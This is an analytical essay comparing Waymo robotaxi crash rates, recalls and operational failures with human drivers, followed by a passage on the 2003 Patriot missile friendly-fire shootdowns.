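Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. Based on the company's percentages, its cars had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, and three fatal or serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Chance has a larger effect on small counts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that would fit the observed count reasonably well. The interval corresponds to a reduction of 79% to 85% for 182 crashes and about 85% to 99% for three crashes. Both ranges leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, whose 32% correction is a national estimate, though reporting habits may differ between cities.

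The advantage varies by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
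| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest in crashes that a driver can usually prevent by watching the road and obeying the signals. It is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

These results have been stable as the mileage has grown. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) reported 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, repeated the analysis at 56.7 million miles. It reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to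 99%) and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's researchers produced those papers, although anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The fullest outside check is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They started with 977 separate incidents that robotaxi companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the written description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

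Waymo cars with no driver had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers on similar roads in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though the institute had handled unreported crashes quite differently.

IIHS's and Waymo's estimates agree less in individual cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's overall crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's method gives 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, since IIHS included crashes without injuries, but the human benchmarks may also explain some of the gap. IIHS used the whole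 urban area around each city, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the denser districts where its cars drive and where people crash more.

Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the mileage and for the descriptions of its crashes. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read companies' crash narratives and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Even when told to use only the contact points, the model tended to follow the company's framing.

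Jang therefore relied on the contact points. In rear-end crashes that caused at least a clear injury, an inflated airbag or a tow, robotaxis struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. IIHS's mileage-based result is consistent with this. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them from behind 40% less often. The 40% reduction is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis are hit from behind more often because they brake erratically, though it does not rule out such braking in particular cases.

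Empty cars are another possible source of bias, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 14% of those with an empty robotaxi injured somebody, compared with 44% when it had passengers and 66% for human-driven vehicles. He attributes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity to empty cars. Waymo answers that airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82%. So empty cars may make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they cannot account for most of the reduction.

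Insurance claims can be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers without relying on police reports. In a study of 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re and described by Waymo, Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have more safety equipment, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

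### An early warning about dusk and turns

In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding published a less favourable comparison of 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human-driven ones, matched by the conditions in which they happened. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident than human-driven ones in most conditions, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning. If correct, this would fit the pattern of machines doing well on average but badly in harder conditions.

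The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The automated group mixed self-driving cars with cars whose drivers were using assistance features, and many of its reports came from companies testing on Californian roads. Those companies had to report even trivial contacts, while the human accidents came from police records. Both samples also contained only accidents, with no count of the miles driven in each condition, so a fleet that worked mostly in the early evening would have had more accidents at dusk even if its cars were no more likely to crash then.

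Later evidence on turns is much more reassuring. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's 96% reduction in crashes at intersections also includes many turning crashes. Neither result strictly refutes Abdel-Aty and Ding, who combined different kinds of turn and different kinds of vehicle. The dusk result is still unresolved because public figures for human mileage are not broken down by time of day.

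### Other companies

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish enough about their mileage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed crashes that companies had reported from August 2025 to mid-March 2026. Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 but none in the review period. It also redacts almost everything of interest from its reports, including the description of what happened. Without the mileage or the circumstances of the crashes, the absence of reported injuries could reflect either good driving or low mileage.

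Zoox, owned by Amazon, reported five injury crashes in the period, and May Mobility reported two. These counts include crashes with a safety driver on board. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. In February 2026, the Chinese operator Apollo Go announced that its cars had covered more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data.

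Some evidence suggests that safety differs between robotaxi operators. Before General Motors closed its Cruise robotaxi business, 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies, according to Teoh and colleagues. The difference could reflect reporting habits, but it is a reason not to assume that every robotaxi matches Waymo's record.

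### Deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's mileage is too small to compare them. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than people. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, its chance of covering n miles without one is:

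P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

A fleet can show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate by driving n miles without a death, if n is large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That chance is e^(−rn), where r is the human rate, and setting it to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.00. Since r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles.

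Waymo has nearly reached that distance, but people have died in crashes that involved its cars:

- In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with another car stopped behind it when a speeding human driver hit the queue. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls it the first fatal crash to involve a fully driverless vehicle, and finds Waymo not at fault.
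- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn off the road. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI.
- In August 2026, an SUV struck a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him into a Waymo, as Ardary (2026) reports in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

In all three, a human driver or rider caused the first impact. Entering zero deaths in Kalra and Paddock's formula would still be wrong, because the human rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. Counted by involvement, Waymo had two deaths in the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. At the 2016 human rate, the expected number of deaths is 2.96, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. With two deaths, the fleet would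 need about 578 million miles to pass the test. The human rate is a rough comparison because it covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets.

The journalist David Zipper was sceptical of the whole record in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). His title is still correct about deaths, but there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver in terms of injuries on city streets.

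### Errors that the crash rate leaves out

Understanding AI also reviewed the reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest someone else was clearly at fault. In the crashes where Waymo's driving may have contributed, the car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp with no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it. Just over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

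Waymo's safety comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. The second exclusion is methodologically fair, since police records also don't list human drivers who cause a crash without contact. But it leaves out one of the main ways a cautious machine can hurt people, and nobody knows whether robotaxis cause such crashes more often than human drivers do.

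Many errors cause no crash. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents NHTSA has listed happened after the date when Waymo said its fix was in place. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Such errors, like the entries into freeway construction zones, can persist for a long time without affecting the crash rate.

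### Comparison with an attentive driver

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones, so one could reasonably expect a machine to do more than beat that average. Waymo also compares its cars with a simulated driver who is always sober and attentive, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model is used.

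A test starts with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light. Engineers simulate how Waymo's software responds, using sensor data from a test track, real roads or a computer model. They then put the NIEON driver in the same position, with a reaction time based on data from human drivers. They simulate it braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep the best result. Waymo's software has to do at least as well as the NIEON driver in each group of similar scenarios, such as one type of conflict with cyclists, so that good results in other groups cannot make up for poor results in one.

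This standard is very demanding in some respects. No real driver watches the road all the time, and a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out. In reconstructions of fatal crashes where the driver had to respond to someone else's action, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

The test is also lenient because the simulated driver takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's car had already chosen, so the comparison measures only the reaction to danger. A careful person might have slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency. The test covers only scenarios that engineers have thought of or recorded, and these are not weighted by how often they occur. Success therefore shows that the car reacts quickly in known kinds of conflict, but not how it copes with situations that nobody anticipated.

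### The collision in Santa Monica

During school drop-off on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the car had just let out a passenger in front of the school and was driving at 17 mph with no one inside. The girl got out of a vehicle in a queue across the street, went round its front and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services.

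In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. It says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Waymo's claim is plausible, since a person's slower reaction matters most when someone appears suddenly at close range.

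However, the claim compares reactions from the same starting speed, and investigators have questioned that speed. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the hour, the other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car hit the child where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

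The car would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below about 16 mph if it had braked equally hard over the same distance. For a given braking force and distance, the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds is fixed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 gives 17² − 6² = 253, whose square root is 15.9. A human driver who reacted more slowly would have needed to approach even more slowly to stop in time. Some parents would drive that slowly outside a school. The NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the cause.

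ReD ("Reference Driver"), a newer model than NIEON that Waymo (2026) introduced in June, could address this question. It simulates how a careful driver forms expectations about other people and acts on them, which can include slowing down before any conflict begins. The paper behind it, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that their partner, Delft University of Technology, received Waymo funding for part of the research. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could use it to estimate how fast a careful driver would have approached the school.

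## Floods, closed lanes, police signals and failed traffic lights

Waymo's cars brake well for someone who steps into the road, but they have done worse when they had plenty of time and struggled to work out what to do. Waymo has filed five recalls with NHTSA over such situations since December 2025. In a software recall, the company reports a defect to the regulator and corrects it, in most cases by sending an update to every car, and the cars usually stay on the road.

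| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software update, November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for possibly impassable water on faster roads | Tighter operating limits; final remedy in development at filing |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, June 2026 |
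| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | No freeway rides; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not keep obeying an officer who was directing traffic by hand | Software update, completed 6 November |

The first three totals come from Waymo's federal filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents, gives 4,488 for November, as does *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the size of the June recall. Because the cars share software, a recall covers most or all of the driverless fleet, so the number of cars recalled is a poor guide to how serious the defect was.

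In several of these cases, the car detected the water or the bus but took the wrong action, so better cameras would not have prevented the errors.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. The water was impassable. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow for potentially impassable water without stopping.

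Slowing down is much less useful for floodwater than for many other uncertain obstacles, where it gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less violent. Cameras and lasers mostly register the water's surface, so the depth stays uncertain as the car gets closer, and driving slowly does not keep the car from floating. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and tells drivers to turn around. A careful driver who could not judge the depth would turn around, but many drivers continue into the water.

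The filing does not explain why the defect affected only faster roads. The software may have given more weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic. Suppose the harm from entering deep water is 1,000 units, as for the solid object in the earlier example, and the harm from stopping is 10 on a quiet street and 50 on a fast road. A planner that minimises expected harm should stop on the quiet street if the chance of deep water exceeds 1%, but on the fast road only if it exceeds 5%. If the software put the chance at 3%, the car would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road. Because floods are rare, engineers also have few cases for checking whether that 3% is accurate.

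Waymo's first remedy, which took effect the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. On 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. Like other operating limits, the restrictions make the hazard rarer but do not eliminate it. For example, a burst water main on a dry day would probably not trigger a weather control.

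### Closed freeway lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs. Better perception or a better map would help a car recognise a closure, but the car might still enter the coned-off lane if it ranked a merging lorry as the greater danger. Elliot Slade, one of the Bay Area passengers, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a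 merge and then sped down the closed lane, and that nobody answered the call for help, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The cones that close a lane leave gaps a car could drive through. American guidance allows up to 130 feet between them along a straight stretch of a 65 mph road. Drivers normally treat the row as a continuous barrier anyway, because they know there may be workers behind it. Software that looks for free space has to be programmed with that convention or learn it from examples.

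All 13 entries happened on three days. One would expect this clustering from identical software. The entries may involve only a handful of badly handled sites, so they are weaker evidence about closures in general than they seem. Once one car has entered a closed lane by mistake, the operator could mark the closure on every other car's map within minutes, a remedy that human drivers lack.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It also changed how it identified planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

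Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes. According to Rivers, the company reported eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. None of the 11 incidents involved an injury or a collision.

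The two series are similar in size, with 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. But Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly, and it had suspended some freeway driving during the spring. The update may have made each encounter with a closure safer, but it did not solve the problem. Waymo says the new recall concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car enters a closed lane and keeps driving, which is much the same behaviour as the old recall covered.

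### The traffic break and California's freeway ban

The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind the police traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Rivers and to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The car did not hit the patrol vehicles, so it had presumably detected them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic to overtake.

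Human drivers can also find a traffic break puzzling. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being "plenty confused" by the first one he saw after moving to California. A patrol car with its lights on was weaving across every lane. He slowed down and stayed behind it, because an officer driving like that was unlikely to want anyone to pass. He had no rule for traffic breaks, but knowing what police lights generally mean was enough. This is one driver's memory, so it doesn't show how many people respond incorrectly.

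Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open freeway with no cones, so the improvement may never have applied on Interstate 280, even though both situations require nearly the same skill of giving way to someone with authority over the road.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. The ban covers passenger service and driverless testing on freeways, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A department spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars' entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had recurred despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed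 the May incidents. Nobody had been hurt, and whether the ban was proportionate depends on the standard used to judge it.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. To resume freeway rides in California, it must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition is sensible because it covers more than the two November incidents, and Waymo's last fix was too narrow.

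### Hand signals and emergency crews

The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of him, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

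If a police officer tells a driver to wait and a bus then passes between them, the driver will normally keep waiting. The order still applies while the officer is out of sight. Software has to store the order separately from the image of the officer and decide whether a new gesture, a long enough absence or the traffic light cancels it. Each of these can mislead. An officer may walk away without a final signal, and a car that waits for one could block the junction indefinitely.

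Waymo finished sending out the update on 6 November, the same day as the traffic break. In both situations police overrode the normal rules, using arm signals in one and a patrol car in the other. Even if the update works perfectly at junctions, it did not prevent the freeway error.

Fire crews had complained about robotaxis well before this. By August 2023, when both Cruise and Waymo operated in San Francisco, the city's fire department had counted 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. In one of them, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. Human drivers also get in the way of fire engines, but the department's count does not show how often. A firefighter can shout at a driver to back up, and most drivers will understand at once, but if the car is empty, the crew has to reach a remote employee or move the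 car themselves.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software accounted for this rule, and its cars usually followed it at first. On 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault that led to the December recall.

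In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a conflict between two reasonable rules. The car had to stay stopped for a school bus, but it also had to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. The rules had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved past the stop arm to let the bus proceed.

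People make mistakes around school buses because they are distracted, impatient or ignorant of the law. A person would probably never drive past one out of courtesy to its driver. The fault also appeared on familiar streets where the cars had previously performed better, because engineers had changed another part of the software. An update can therefore cause an automated fleet to mishandle a situation it used to handle well.

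Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo sent every affected car a correction that made staying stopped the higher priority. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The Robot Report notes that in one of the 19, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

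Some of those five incidents may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that cannot explain the later ones. Austin had recorded 23 incidents by late January 2026, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the incidents had continued after the recall. The district supplied seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two of Waymo's cars, and recorded two or three more violations afterwards. A car can pass a stopped bus for several reasons, such as failing to see a stop arm behind a tree, and the November correction addressed only one of these reasons.

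Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging, and may mean that later updates dealt with the remaining causes. But the evidence is limited, because the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation. NHTSA's inquiry into the repair should be able to use the cars' recordings.

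### Failed traffic lights and remote assistance

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, some in the middle of traffic. Videos of the stopped cars spread widely, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, lists the episode among the company's public embarrassments.

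California law requires drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so. The company said a few days later that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm their interpretation of the scene, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars that could probably have crossed safely stood still while waiting for a response.

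A self-driving car requests remote assistance when its software is not confident enough about a scene or cannot find a path. The car slows or stops and sends the assistant its camera views with a question, such as whether a road is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car checks the suggestion against its sensors and does the driving. Because the assistant does not steer, a connection delay of a second or two does little harm, but a delay of ten minutes can leave the car standing in a junction.

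An operator can serve a large fleet with few assistants because cars usually need help at different times. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That is ample if each car rarely needs help and the requests are unrelated.

During a power cut, robotaxis' requests for help become correlated. In an invented example, a city has 600 robotaxis and 20 assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer, so the assistants can handle 40 requests a minute.

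- **Normal day.** Each car asks about once an hour, which makes 10 requests a minute. On average only five assistants are busy, and hardly any car has to wait.
- **Power cut.** Each car asks after every six minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the fleet would produce about 92 requests a minute, more than twice what the assistants can handle.

With 40 answers a minute shared among 600 cars, each car gets one every 15 minutes. It spends 6 of those minutes driving and half a minute with an assistant, so it waits for the other 8.5. At any moment, about 340 cars are waiting. The stationary cars also hold up other traffic, including any staff the company sends to move them.

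The operator could hire more assistants, but in this example it would need about 46, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could instead have the cars send fewer requests, which is what Waymo chose. Waymo said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions with failed lights more decisively.

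This makes sense for dark signals, because the rule is simple and the cars had already crossed thousands of them. But if a car misreads a junction where an officer has taken over from the dead lights, it may now proceed without confirmation from an assistant. The remedy also applies only to power cuts. An earthquake, a citywide mobile network failure or a sudden flood could also confuse hundreds of cars at once, and the first two might cut their connection to the assistants as well.

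Human drivers also sometimes handle junctions with failed traffic lights badly, but each decides alone, so one driver's hesitation does not make others wait longer for permission to proceed. Waymo's remedy for construction zones relies partly on more remote assistance, so requests can queue there too. Remote staff should be able to manage seven cars entering closed lanes in one day, but a car that has misread a closure may not ask for help.

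### How often people make the same errors

None of these incidents shows that robotaxis do worse than people, because people make most of the same errors. Some of the figures for human errors are large.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than half of US flood drownings to people driving into dangerous water. Some of these drivers could not see the water at night, and others saw it but misjudged it, much as the Waymo did. Nobody counts the drivers who get through a flooded road or turn around, so there is no human rate per mile or per flood to compare with Waymo's. The April incident is also a single event, and Waymo has not published how many floods its cars avoided.

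The best data on human drivers in construction zones cover crashes. In a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 64% of highway contractors said that a vehicle had crashed into one of their work zones in the past year. Such a survey would miss all 11 of Waymo's autumn incidents, because the cars hit nothing. Human drivers presumably also enter closed lanes without crashing, by following a works lorry through a gap or moving over too late, but no national count of these entries exists. Waymo's cars record theirs, and regulators hear about many of them. This difference in reporting makes Waymo's cars look worse by comparison, although they may in fact be worse.

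School buses offer the best chance to compare human drivers with robotaxis, but the available figures do not show which is more likely to stop. In a one-day survey in 2019 by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, about 131,000 bus drivers in 39 states reported that 95,319 vehicles had passed them illegally, or roughly seven for every ten buses. Robotaxis in Austin had far fewer incidents, 23 in several months, but the survey counts violations per bus, and robotaxis make up a tiny part of the traffic that a bus meets.

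A police official in Austin's school district argued that people learn faster than Waymo's software, because 98% of drivers who receive one citation there do not receive another. This is a poor comparison because a driver who has been cited may not encounter another stopped bus for weeks, while Waymo's cars, all running the same software, encounter them across the city every school day. Almost any driver with that much exposure would be caught twice unless their error rate were close to zero. The district could reasonably expect the violations to stop after one correction and a public assurance, so his complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of the repairs.

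Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires knowing what share of each group's encounters with stopped buses end in a violation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that bus cameras in a city record 5,000 violations in a year and that robotaxis commit 20 of them, or 0.4%. If robotaxis made up 1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they would be about 60% less likely than human drivers to pass it illegally. If they made up only 0.1%, they would be four times as likely. The cameras could provide the robotaxis' actual share of these encounters if somebody also counted the vehicles that stopped.

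Waymo has at least part of this information. Its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall, but the filing gives no rates. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also reports Waymo's claim that its corrected software does better than human drivers around school buses. Outsiders could test that claim if Waymo published how many stopped buses its cars have encountered since the correction and how many they have passed.

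## Telling targets from civilians and friendly forces

A robotaxi that cannot make sense of a scene can usually slow down or stop, but an air-defence crew cannot safely wait to identify an approaching aircraft. The crew may be killed if the aircraft is hostile, yet firing at one that isn't would kill the people on board. Investigators have documented two such failures in unusual detail. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software reported incoming missiles. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser, USS Vincennes, mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, although the ship's system was tracking it correctly.

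### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot combines a radar, a computer and interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. In the other two American engagements, Patriot destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

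The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's equipment for answering "friend or foe" radio queries had a fault, probably a power failure, and no cockpit warning alerted the crew. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of a reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them as it began to descend.

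People had several chances to catch the error. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them, and had about a minute to decide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its path was about to change. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they fired.

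Patriot was working as a decision support system in this case, since the crew launched the missile. Their approval was a weak safeguard because they had almost no other information to check the computer's answer against.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before the system could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains how this precaution failed about ten days later. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

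Patriot had become an autonomous weapon, and the officer who activated it either did not know that or had forgotten. The standby rule made this mistake easier to make because it meant that an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to shoot at by mistake. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles. Patriot also made two mistaken engagements, only about one per 20,500 sorties. That rate is rough, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. Because there were so few real missiles, the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes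 had stayed at two, the share would have been about 0.2%. Software that suits a heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

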